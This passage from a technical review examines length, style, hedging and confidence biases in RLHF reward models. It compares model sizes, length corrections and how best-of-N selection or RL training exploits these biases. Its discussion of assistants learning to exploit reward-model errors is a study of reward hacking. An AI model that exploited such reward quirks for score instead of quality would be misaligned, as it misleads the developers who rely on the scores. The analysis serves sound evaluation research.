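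Averaging over domains is a more serious problem. In the original *RM-Bench* ranking, the top model had a Hard accuracy of 46.6% overall but only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Suppose a model has a mean margin of 3 in one domain, where it is nearly always right, and 0.25 in another, with the same bonus of 0.5 in both. Its averaged accuracies are 89% on Easy and 70% on Hard, which convert to a standardised gap of 0.69 instead of 1. A domain with accuracy near 100% therefore makes the bonus look smaller than it is. If larger models get near 100% in more domains, even the falls of 26% and 33% overstate the benefit of size.

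If each of the 1,327 items is counted once, the standard error on a standardised gap is roughly 0.06 to 0.08. The rise from 0.6B to 1.7B is well within that error, and so is most of the last Llama step. The total fall across each family is about four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

We can also infer only the ratio of the bonus to the quality margins from accuracies, not its size in score points. Reward models use very different scales. On *RewardBench 2*, Fein and colleagues found that chosen answers outscored rejected ones by an average of 10.7 points for the 8B Qwen3 model and 2.8 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The ratio is still more useful than the size in points, because developers tune the strength of training to the scale of the scores.

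### Why φ falls when accuracy rises

φ has the same weakness as the raw style gap, and it is easier to prove. When the longer answer comes first in half of the pairs,

φ(model) − φ(labels) = 2 × (L − S)

where L is the share of all pairs in which the model wrongly prefers the longer answer, and S the share in which it wrongly prefers the shorter one. The model's φ differs from the labels' φ only because of errors, so the difference can never exceed twice the error rate. A model with 72% accuracy can be at most 0.56 away from the labels. At 90% the limit is 0.20, and at 99% it is 0.02.

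The estimate for the earliest stage of *WorldPM*'s training assumed that the longer answer wins 60% of pairs. Out of every 100 pairs, the model wrongly preferred the longer answer in 17.2 and the shorter one in 10.8, so its φ was 0.13 above the labels' 0.20. If both kinds of error were halved, the excess would fall to 0.06, but the share of errors favouring the longer answer would stay at 61%. φ alone would therefore make the model look less biased even though it had only become more accurate.

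Wang and colleagues observed a better pattern, in which accuracy improved only on the pairs where the shorter answer had won, so the errors became both fewer and less lopsided. Accuracy started at 82% on pairs the longer answer had won and 57% on pairs the shorter answer had won. Converted to normal quantiles, these differ by 0.74, and the difference would fall to 0.53 once accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs reached 65%. This difference is an imperfect measure of the length bonus, because the two groups contain different questions and voters' own taste for length contributes to it. But it shrinks for a reason other than improved overall accuracy, which makes the forum study stronger evidence than its φ curves alone.

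The right value of φ also depends on the test set. Wang and colleagues found an extreme case in MBPP-Plus, which contains four models' right and wrong solutions to short programming tasks. For three of the models, the correlation between being longer and being correct was weak, from −0.13 to +0.05. For Claude 3 Haiku it was −0.62, so the correct program was usually the shorter one. A perfect judge would have a φ of −0.62 on the Claude 3 Haiku pairs and look strongly biased against length. Wang and colleagues dropped them from their evaluation.

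### What larger models pick from many answers

Best-of-N sampling avoids some of these problems because it tests a reward model on ordinary answers to the same prompt. If the candidates' scores and lengths are roughly normal and have correlation ρ, the top-scoring answer is on average about ρ × e standard deviations longer than a typical candidate, where e is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of e is about 2.3 for 64 candidates and 2.8 for 256, so with a correlation of 0.10, the answer picked from 64 candidates is longer by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

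For each prompt in Alpaca Eval and Arena Hard, Wang and colleagues sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used 7B and 72B checkpoints from their forum training to select the best one. On both sets, the average length of the selected answer fell during training and was lower for the 72B model than for the 7B model. Because both sizes were given the same candidates, this is the clearest sign that scale changes what a reward model does in use.

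Picking shorter answers does not settle whether the larger model is less biased. A model that has stopped rewarding length and one that has begun to penalise it will both pick shorter answers than a model that still rewards it. Telling them apart requires comparing the length of the chosen answers with the average length of all 256 candidates, which Wang and colleagues do not discuss.

On Arena Hard, the answers that the 72B model chose scored clearly higher than those the 7B model chose, with or without style control, and the score kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, the raw score mostly followed length, the two models scored similarly until the researchers controlled for length, and the 72B model did best after only 600,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the instructions given to the AI judges. The Arena Hard judge is told to consider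 whether an answer is concise, whereas the Alpaca Eval judge is told only to choose the answer that people would prefer. On this account, the shift towards shorter answers improved the Arena Hard score but not the Alpaca Eval score.

### Selection after ordinary fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also ran best-of-64 tests with reward models fine-tuned on ordinary preference datasets, and these results are less favourable to larger models. Alpaca Eval publishes a raw win rate and an estimate of what that rate would be if the answers were as long as the baseline's. The drop from the first to the second roughly measures how much a win rate depends on length. The table gives that drop in percentage points, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results.

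| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 7B, forum pairs first | 72B | 72B, forum pairs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.7 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| RLHFlow | 7.0 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 10.7 |

The drop is larger at 72B in every pairing. Training on the forum pairs first, which should make a model less dependent on style, reduced the drop in two of three cases at 7B and in none at 72B.

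Much of this may come from the models that wrote the answers rather than from the reward models. The 7B reward models chose among answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 72B reward models among answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which may write longer answers whatever the reward model prefers. The pattern also differs on Arena Hard, where style control lowered the score in five of six cases at 7B and raised it in four of six at 72B, though never by more than 1.8 points. A fair test would give both reward models the same candidates, as the experiment with 256 samples did.

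### Correlations within a prompt

Fein and colleagues test every reward model on the same candidates. The three Skywork-V2 models are the useful ones in the AlpacaEval test because they also have *RM-Bench* results.

| Reward model | *RM-Bench* style gap | Standardised gap | Correlation with length within prompts | Extra length of the best of 64, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 35.5 | 1.18 | +0.088 | +0.21 |
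| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 21.8 | 0.87 | +0.065 | +0.15 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 10.5 | 0.78 | +0.134 | +0.31 |

The last column uses the approximation above, not measured lengths. Within the Qwen3 family, the larger model relies less on length. Its correlation with length is 26% lower than the smaller model's, the same proportional drop as in the standardised gap, though with two models the match may well be a coincidence. The Llama model doesn't fit this pattern, because it has the smallest style gap of the three on either measure but the strongest correlation with length when it ranks ordinary answers. A developer who chose it for its *RM-Bench* results would get the longest selected answers of the three.

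Some of that correlation may be deserved, since the candidates came from a 1B model whose longer answers may often be better. Fein and colleagues' correction partly tests this. For this test, they computed the length direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 other prompts. Removing that direction cut the average absolute correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. An AI judge then compared the new picks with the old ones. Controlling for length, the new picks' win rate was between 51.5% and 51.8% for all three Skywork models, where 50% means no change. A little of these models' preference for length was therefore making their picks worse, by about the same amount at 0.6B and 8B. The win rate was 54.4% for DeBERTa, the oldest model, which had the strongest correlation. It was 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which already leaned slightly towards short answers, so the correction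 made that model's picks worse.

There was almost nothing for reward models to exploit in grade-school math, where answers can be checked. Fein and colleagues had each model choose among 64 attempts at each of 807 problems. Removing the length direction raised DeBERTa's share of correct picks from 32.8% to 36.4% and moved each of the four newer models by 0.2 points or less. Size helped much more than this correction did. Skywork-Qwen-8B picked a correct answer 71.9% of the time and the 0.6B model 65.8%, although neither model's scores correlated noticeably with length on these attempts. The published correction that works on all prompts together introduced length correlations of +0.07 to +0.15 in the four newer models and lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

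Larger models also did better in the Skywork team's own selection tests. On RMB, a benchmark that includes choosing the best of several answers, average accuracy rose from 68.8% at 0.6B to 76.2% at 8B with Qwen3 and from 70.6% at 1B to 82.5% at 8B with Llama. In a separate test on tasks with checkable answers, nearly all the models kept choosing better answers as the number of candidates grew. If a shortcut had dominated the scores, the choices should have got worse, because a larger pool contains more extreme examples of the shortcut. However, a preference for length does little harm on such tasks if right and wrong answers are about equally long.

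### How training amplifies a small preference

Reinforcement learning can push much harder than best-of-64. Under the formula for the ideal trained assistant, and again assuming roughly normal scores and lengths, training moves the average length by

ρ × s/β

standard deviations, where s is the standard deviation of the scores among the starting model's answers and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Best-of-64 has about the same effect as s/β = 2.3. With s/β = 10, a correlation of 0.10 lengthens the average answer by a full standard deviation. Lowering the correlation from 0.088 to 0.065, as the larger Qwen3 model does, would reduce the shift from 0.88 to 0.65. This is a real improvement, but a developer who trained a third harder would lose it.

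Training runs fall on both sides of this calculation. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment on WebGPT, the labels favoured longer answers only slightly, yet longer answers accounted for nearly all the reward gained in training. Lamparth and colleagues trained an assistant against Skywork-Llama-8B without a length penalty, and its answers grew by only 12 tokens. That fits the hope that better scores on *RM-Bench* mean less lengthening, though the result comes from one reward model and one assistant.

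The calculation also assumes that score rises with length at a constant rate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for assuming this or for not modelling the relationship at all, and fits it with a small separate model. The assumption is clearly wrong for the newer reward models that penalised mathematics answers only when they were padded. With these models, training would stop lengthening answers at some point. A reward could also be flat over the lengths in a benchmark and rise beyond them. *RM-Bench* can't detect this because it has three fixed versions of each answer.

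### Style gaps and the assistants trained on them

Liu and colleagues tested whether *RM-Bench* predicts the style of the trained assistant. They used four reward models from the Allen Institute's Tülu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset, and the four assistants trained against them with PPO under the same settings. They measured how much each assistant's score on Arena Hard changed under style control. Assistants depended less on style when their reward models had higher Hard accuracy on chat questions.

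The trend rests on four points, and the reward models were trained on different data, so the result is weak evidence about size. Reward models trained on these datasets were also poor judges by later standards, averaging between 52% and 60% on *RM-Bench*. Hard accuracy depends on both the bonus and how well the reward model judges content. In the invented example, it rises from 40% to 84% with no change in the bonus. The assistants may have depended less on style because their reward models could recognise good content, which would help them even if the bonus stayed the same.

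A second test compared *RM-Bench* accuracy with the assistants' performance in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the older RewardBench. Those p-values fit a sample of 12, as four assistants in three areas would give. Liu and colleagues used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, reasoning that answers about code vary less in style. This choice is reasonable, but with so few points it could account for much of the difference between the benchmarks.

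The best evidence on how reward model size affects trained assistants is still the *Nemotron-Cascade* comparison, in which the assistants trained with smaller reward models lost more under style control. Wang and colleagues also trained a 32B assistant against two 72B reward models, one of which had first learned from the forum pairs. The assistant scored 93.1 on Arena Hard with the forum pairs and 91.1 without them, while its Alpaca Eval scores were nearly the same, at 91.0 and 90.9. Because both reward models were the same size, this comparison does not test the effect of size, and it covers scores, not answer lengths.

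### Shorter answers without a larger model

Changes to the training loss can also affect the length of an assistant's answers. A reward model can give an unusually high score to an answer with unusually large activations. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Bradley-Terry training makes the size of activations vary too much between answers. They identify this variation as the main source of over-optimisation, in which a reward model fits its training pairs increasingly well but judges unfamiliar answers worse.

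The proposed remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero. This restricts the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free, and discourages outliers. With 8B reward models, it raised accuracy on difficult *RM-Bench* comparisons by more than 5%. Assistants trained on the resulting scores wrote 40% shorter answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 and had a 7% higher win rate.

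The 40% reduction is large and didn't require a bigger base model. It also suggests that the average bonus for length is only part of what training exploits. Training favors whatever scores highest, so a few very high scores for long answers can matter more than a mild preference for length across ordinary ones, and neither φ nor the style gap would detect them. Hong and colleagues' result doesn't prove that length caused the extreme scores, and training may have begun exploiting another cue even though answers got shorter.

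Averaging several reward models is another way to suppress extreme scores. If each model made its own mistakes, an answer that one overrated would not be overrated by the rest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this in both reinforcement learning and selection among samples. They found that an assistant trained against one reward model often scored no better on another trained on the same data, so much of what it had learned to exploit was specific to the first. Ensembles reduced this problem, and they worked better when their members differed in pretraining and not just fine-tuning.

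Averaging several reward models still left some forms of exploitation because every model made similar errors. A preference for length learned from the labels is likely to be such an error, since reward models of any size trained on the same pairs will tend to share it. If they do, neither a larger model nor an average of several would stop an assistant from learning to exploit it.

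## How much of the preference for length is deserved

When reward models learn from the labels to prefer longer answers, that preference is a fault only if people are wrong to have it. If longer answers are often better because they contain more, a reward model that ignores length is missing useful evidence. Whether larger reward models improve by relying less on length therefore depends on how much of the preference was deserved.

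### Longer answers often contain more

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the appeal of an answer into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, measured with conditional entropy, and it rose with word count in GPT-4's answers.

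In a test meant to separate length from information, GPT-4 answered questions under different prompts and then judged each version against its ordinary answers. Repeating the same answer three times added length but no information, and these answers won less than half of their comparisons. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers that covered more aspects of the question won, and concise ones lost. The judge seems to have rewarded length only when it added information.

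Human raters agreed with this order. The table shows how often each version beat GPT-4's ordinary answers on AlpacaEval. The last column gives each version's win rate as scored by the AI judge, after the benchmark's standard correction for length.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human raters | AI judge | AI judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
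| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge was close to the human raters, and the length correction moved it away from them. People preferred the answers in the last row two to one, but their corrected win rate is slightly below 50%. Length-controlled win rates, which many studies of reward models use to measure quality, can therefore penalise detail that people want.

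All ten reward models tested by Hu and colleagues scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but human raters preferred the answers in the same order. The reward models may still have overvalued detail. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the human win rates imply that going from concise to ordinary answers is worth about 4.5 times as much as going from ordinary to detailed ones. The ratio was lower for nine of the ten reward models, so they valued the second step more, relative to the first, than people did. This comparison is rough because it uses average scores and average win rates.

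*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports a similar levelling off in one reward model. Scores rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, as one would expect if very short answers tend to be incomplete. The paper's limitations section leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. It notes that thorough explanations usually get better ratings than brief, vague ones, and that some users explicitly ask for long answers.

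More information does not make an answer correct, however. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested AI judges on questions about images. When the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of pairs, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When that share rose to half, their accuracy dropped to slightly above chance.

### Rewriting answers at a different length

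The most direct evidence that some of the preference is undeserved comes from changing an answer's length while keeping its meaning. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) did this with 50,000 preference pairs, using GPT-4o-mini to add or remove filler, repetition and redundant sentences and a classifier to check that the meaning hadn't changed. A 3B reward model then scored the original and rewritten pairs. For 47% of the original pairs, the model's preference reversed in more than half of the rewritten comparisons.

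Under their rules, a reward model shows length bias if it prefers the longer of two equally good answers, or a longer answer that is worse. Preferring the better answer is acceptable whatever its length, so a model may favour long answers every time, provided they are better.

Kim and colleagues measured the 47% with a small reward model, using only pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. Length is most likely to have decided the outcome in such pairs, so the figure does not apply to preference data in general. It does show that much of the model's preference for longer answers had nothing to do with content.

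### Subtracting length from the score

If length told a reward model something useful about quality, subtracting its effect should make the model less accurate. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, found that it usually does the opposite. Theirs is the fitted-curve correction that moved FsfairX's style gap from 39 points to −20. It treats each score as a sum:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x)

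where r* is the true reward and b, which the curve estimates, is a bonus that depends only on length. The method requires no retraining and no labels.

On RewardBench, the best version of the length correction, which also included a fixed penalty per character, raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. It lowered accuracy for four of them, by about a point at most. With the curve but no penalty, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023.

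Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to label training pairs for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Compared with labels from uncorrected scores, these labels raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. Those win rates may favor short answers too much, but the researchers also tested the models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. In one configuration, training on uncorrected labels lowered Gemma's average on these benchmarks from 63.7 to 55.3, and training on corrected labels lowered it less. The benchmarks do not reward long answers for their own sake, so these results are better evidence than the win rates that the reward models had given length too much weight.

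The correction relies on the strong assumption that, on average, knowing the lengths of two answers doesn't help you judge which is better. Hu and colleagues' human ratings contradict it. The same assumption affects the "gameability" test, which measures how much an assistant's win rate changes when the assistant is told to be detailed or concise. Huang and colleagues count a lower figure as better, but a judge that agreed with Hu and colleagues' raters would have a high gameability, because those raters cared a great deal whether an answer was detailed or concise.

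The gains on RewardBench show that most of these reward models overweighted length, but not that the right weight is the one that makes the correlation between reward and length zero.

### The cost of removing length

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang and colleagues) compares a correction for length alone with a broader method, patterning, which gives each training pair a weight and retrains the reward model on the reweighted data. To find the weights, the researchers sample many slightly altered copies of the trained model and measure each copy's loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons in *RM-Bench*. If the copies with low loss on a given pair also tend to have low loss on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The researchers solve for weights that should raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Hard ones. About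 5% of the pairs get a negative weight, and the researchers swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs.

The length-only version reduced a pair's weight in proportion to how much longer its chosen answer was, but did not change the weights of pairs with extreme differences. Both versions used a 9B Gemma 2 model and the same 74,508 pairs.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | *RewardBench 2* |
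|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

Correcting for length alone raised Hard accuracy by 30 points, but it also reversed the style gap and lowered the *RewardBench 2* score by 9.4 points. Patterning lowered that score by 1.5 points. These figures come from a single run, and the researchers did not tune the strength of the length correction, so a milder version might do better.

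Even patterning lowered accuracy where length was a good guide. For example, some of *RM-Bench*'s safety questions only sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the wrong response, a refusal, is usually much shorter than the right one. On these questions, patterning cut Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2%, averaged over five runs. The researchers traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a longer answer had beaten a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Resetting their weights to 1 raised accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the overall gain on Hard comparisons.

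Kim and colleagues' correction did more harm than its averages suggest. After retraining on the rewritten pairs, their 3B reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, while its accuracy on pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. They conclude that general performance did not suffer, because the average over RewardBench's categories rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. But the retrained model is within 3 points of 50%, the accuracy of guessing, in every category, so it seems to have stopped using length without having many other ways to judge answers.

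Assistants trained against this reward model still improved. Their answers were 45% shorter than those of assistants trained against the original reward model, and their win rate over Llama 2 7B rose from 28.5% to 32.6% even without length control. This is surprising for a reward model that does little better than chance on benchmarks. Mostly removing the incentive to write at length may have been enough to help.

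### Prompts on which people want the longer answer

A length correction that applies equally to every prompt will be too strong for some and too weak for others. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) observe that people tend to want a long answer when they ask for something to be explained "like I'm five", but a short one when they ask what makes garlic spicy. They also found that the correlation between human ratings and length differed between Reddit forums on cooking, academic life and legal advice.

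Their reward model produces a quality score, a length score, and a prompt-dependent weight for the length score. They compared it with an ordinary reward model, a reward model trained on length-balanced data, and ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality in the same way but drops the length score. All four used a 7B base model and the WebGPT data.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Correlation with length |
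|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | −0.07 |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | −0.02 |

The two uniform corrections more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs and lowered overall accuracy by 3 to 4 points. The prompt-dependent model avoided most of these losses, but it was only one point more accurate overall than the ordinary model. It also had the correlation closest to zero even though it still used length on prompts where it was relevant, so a correlation near zero does not mean that a reward model ignores length.

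The two groups of pairs are less informative than their names imply, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by what the prompt asked for. Annotators may have preferred the longer answer because the question needed one, or because they liked long answers.

The same problem affects the figures in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. The correction lowered a 7B model's accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs in which the chosen answer was longer and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% on the rest. Overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers count this as success because the two figures moved closer together. But the longer answer was chosen in 58% of the test pairs. If those longer answers were better, a reward model that cannot tell which of two answers is better should favor the longer one, and equal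 accuracy on both groups is the wrong goal.

### Who sets the target

Whether the wins were deserved depends on whose judgement counts. In the *WorldPM* tests, style control improved predictions of the Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's labels but made little difference on HelpSteer2.

Style control, which uses length and formatting alongside the scores to predict the labels, made little difference on the expert labels. It considerably improved predictions of the crowd's votes and GPT-4's labels, with larger gains for larger models. Wang and colleagues conclude that such judgements are very sensitive to style unless annotation is carefully controlled.

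This supports the view that part of the crowd's preference for length is undeserved, at least if careful experts are the standard. But the test does not show that the experts ignored length. Style terms add nothing when the labels and the scores give style the same weight, whatever that weight is, and they would add little if the two answers in HelpSteer2's pairs were usually similar in length.

Instructions can also change how much labellers favour length. In the 2021 book-summarisation study, labellers stopped favouring longer summaries once they had to judge how well each one used its length budget. To retrain their model, Kim and colleagues discarded the original human labels and used a 3B reward model's reactions to rewritten answers, rather than human judgement, to decide which preferences to reverse.

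Expert labels are a better guide to correctness than quick votes, but readers' preferences for more or less detail are real, and experts can misjudge them. A developer whose users want full explanations has reason to follow their preference for detail.

### Fixed content or zero correlation

Huang and colleagues want their correction to produce scores that do not correlate with length. Kim and colleagues' rules imply a weaker goal for correction, that changing an answer's length without changing its content should not change its score.

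In the invented example used earlier to explain length bias, quality rises by 0.5 on average with each unit of length. Suppose now that people care only about quality. A perfect judge's scores would still have a correlation of 0.45 with length, purely because longer answers are better on average. Bringing that correlation to zero would mean subtracting 0.5 from the score for every unit of length, so the judge would give the longer of two equally good answers a lower score.

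If a judge's scores have correlation ρ with true quality, it picks the better of two random answers with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The table shows the results of this formula for judges that measure quality with different amounts of error. The first column of results is for a judge that makes the best possible use of length as a proxy for what it cannot assess.

| Error variance | Best use of length | Length has no effect at fixed content | No correlation with length |
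|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (poor judgement) | 70.5% | 66.2% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 (good judgement) | 86.9% | 86.6% | 79.5% |
| 0 (perfect judgement) | 100% | 100% | 85.2% |

When judges ignore length at fixed content, the poor judge loses 4.3 points, the good judge loses 0.3 and the perfect judge loses nothing. If larger base models judge content better, they can stop using length as a stand-in for quality and lose little, whereas a small model may have little else to judge by. Forcing the correlation between length and score to zero makes judges at every level lose at least 7 points, and the perfect judge loses the most.

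How large these losses are depends on the assumed link between length and quality. If longer answers were no better on average, the zero-correlation and fixed-content targets would be the same. But the link seems to differ between prompts in Bu and colleagues' forum data, so a developer aiming for zero correlation would have to estimate it correctly for each kind of prompt. The fixed-content target is easier to defend because it does not require that estimate.

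It is hard to test how much of the preference for length is deserved, because rewriting an answer at a different length usually changes its content a little. *RM-Bench*'s concise chat answers are so much shorter than its detailed ones that they must leave things out, so some of the preference for the detailed versions may be deserved, though preferring a detailed wrong answer to a concise right one is still a mistake.

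Padding wastes a reader's time, so a small penalty for it may be fair. But the penalty should not put a wrong answer ahead of a right one, as it sometimes did when newer reward models scored padded solutions to grade-school math problems.

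## Whether confident tone and familiar phrasing follow the same trend

Researchers have measured the effect of length and Markdown at many model sizes because both are easy to count. There is much less evidence on how size affects reliance on tone and phrasing, which are harder to isolate. Most of it comes from tests by Fein and colleagues on two reward models, the 0.6B and 8B Skywork-V2 models built on Qwen3. These share their training data, but a quirk of either base model would look the same as an effect of size.

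### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested hedging on questions with known answers from GSM8K-MC (multiple-choice grade-school word problems), MMLU, PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong options) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks). They wrote a right and a wrong answer to each question in two ways. The flat version is "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged version begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

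Write C for a flat right answer, I for a flat wrong one, and +U for the added uncertainty. Fein and colleagues argue that an unbiased reward model that can do the task should give

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Hedging makes a correct answer less useful, but it makes a wrong answer less harmful because a warned reader is more likely to check it. Ideally, a reward model would therefore lower the score of a correct answer for hedging and raise the score of a wrong one, rather than ignore tone. It can do this only if it can tell which answers are correct.

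Neither Qwen-based model comes close. The table gives the share of comparisons, in percent, that each reward model decided in the way described.

| Questions | Flat wrong beats hedged wrong, 0.6B | Same, 8B | Hedged right beats flat wrong, 0.6B | Same, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC | 98.2 | 96.7 | 25.4 | 47.1 |
| MMLU | 97.1 | 93.9 | 30.9 | 55.6 |
| PlausibleQA | 94.0 | 76.1 | 24.4 | 62.8 |
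| BigBench | 89.7 | 83.2 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

Both models nearly always prefer a confidently worded wrong answer to a hedged wrong one on the mathematics questions. The larger model does better on the other three sets, most of all on PlausibleQA, but even there it prefers the confidently worded wrong answer three times out of four.

The two right-hand columns show a large improvement, with the hedged right answer beating the unhedged wrong one 28% of the time on average at 0.6B and 53% at 8B. Most of that 25-point gain comes from better judgement of which answer is right. Fein and colleagues report that hedging the right answer lowers accuracy by 30.6 points at 0.6B and 23.1 at 8B. Adding those losses back implies that the two models pick the right answer about 59% and 76% of the time when neither answer is hedged. So 17.5 of the 25 points come from picking the right answer more often, and 7.5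 from penalising the hedge less.

Converting to standard deviations, as was done to separate style from judgement on *RM-Bench*, gives a similar result. The hedge lowers the score by 0.80 standard deviations of the quality margin at 0.6B and by 0.63 at 8B, so the penalty shrinks by about a fifth. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over four very different sets of questions.

Larger size also did not make the penalty for hedging depend more on whether the model was right. Fein and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged versions of the right answer, separating questions the reward model had ranked correctly from those it had ranked wrongly. A good reward model should penalize hedging much less on questions it gets wrong. The 0.6B model preferred the unhedged version 99% of the time when it was right and 91% when it was wrong, compared with 97% and 92% for the 8B model.

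The models did contain the information, though. After the researchers removed a hedging direction from the activations, as they had done for verbosity, the gap between the two kinds of question widened to about 25 points at 0.6B and 20 at 8B. The accuracy lost to hedging shrank to less than 2 points at both sizes, whereas a thirteenfold increase in parameters had removed only a quarter of that loss.

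### Confidence labels

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favour answers that state high confidence, whatever their quality. They appended random confidence scores to answer pairs from RewardBench, 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. When the same answer appeared twice with different scores, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even if people had rejected that answer. When the rejected answer got the high score and the chosen answer the low one, the models picked the rejected answer much more often.

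Leng and colleagues linked this to assistants stating higher confidence after RLHF than before. They fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Compared with ordinary PPO, training Llama 3 8B with this reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.73 points and cut calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 6.44 points. The main tests used 7B and 8B models, so they don't show whether the effect changes with model size.

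Fein and colleagues adapted the test to use the labels "low", "medium" and "high" because some reward models favour particular numbers. They recorded whether each reward model ranked the right answer first and which label it preferred on that answer. If the preferred label reflects what the reward model can judge, it should correlate with ranking the right answer first. A model that always prefers "high" would show no correlation.

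| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Correlation between preferred label and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 0.18 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.35 |

The larger Qwen model does better on both measures, though 0.18 is still a weak correlation. The other rows make it hard to attribute much to size. Skywork-Llama-8B, with the same training pairs and a similar number of parameters, gets 0.35 but loses more accuracy to hedging than Skywork-Qwen-8B, so the two tests of overconfidence rank these models differently. DeBERTa, the oldest and weakest of the five models, penalises hedging least.

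Removing the label directions from the activations doubled the 8B Qwen model's correlation to 0.39 and raised the 0.6B model's to 0.15. The same correction lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. In that model, the preference for a label apparently carried information about correctness, and removing the preference at full strength removed that information too.

### Where the penalty on doubt comes from

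Labels probably explain part of it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four preference datasets and the OpenAssistant DeBERTa model, which Fein and colleagues later tested. For questions about a country's capital, the reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, answers that opened by stressing certainty 0.82, and answers that opened with a hedge −1.86. It penalised expressions of certainty as well as doubt, though it penalised doubt more heavily.

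People also disfavored hedged text, but only slightly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and hedged text won 9% less often than plain text in head-to-head comparisons. As with length, the reward model's preference was much stronger than the one in the human labels.

If the labels matter, changing them at a fixed model size should change the bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They had a language model rewrite human-labelled pairs so that the better answer sounded less assertive and the worse answer more assertive. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. They measured the share of originally correct rankings that became wrong after the rewrite.

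That share was 21.6% for the previous Skywork reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and 6.3% for the V2 model on the same 8B base. The main known difference between the two is the training data, which cut the flips by a factor of more than three. All seven reward models in the study have about 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't test the effect of size directly.

The real improvement is probably even larger, since some rankings flip simply because a rewrite changes the text. Across the nine cues that apply to reward models, the older Skywork model went from right to wrong 499 times and from wrong to right 230 times. For the V2 model, the counts were 288 and 243, so most of its remaining flips look like noise.

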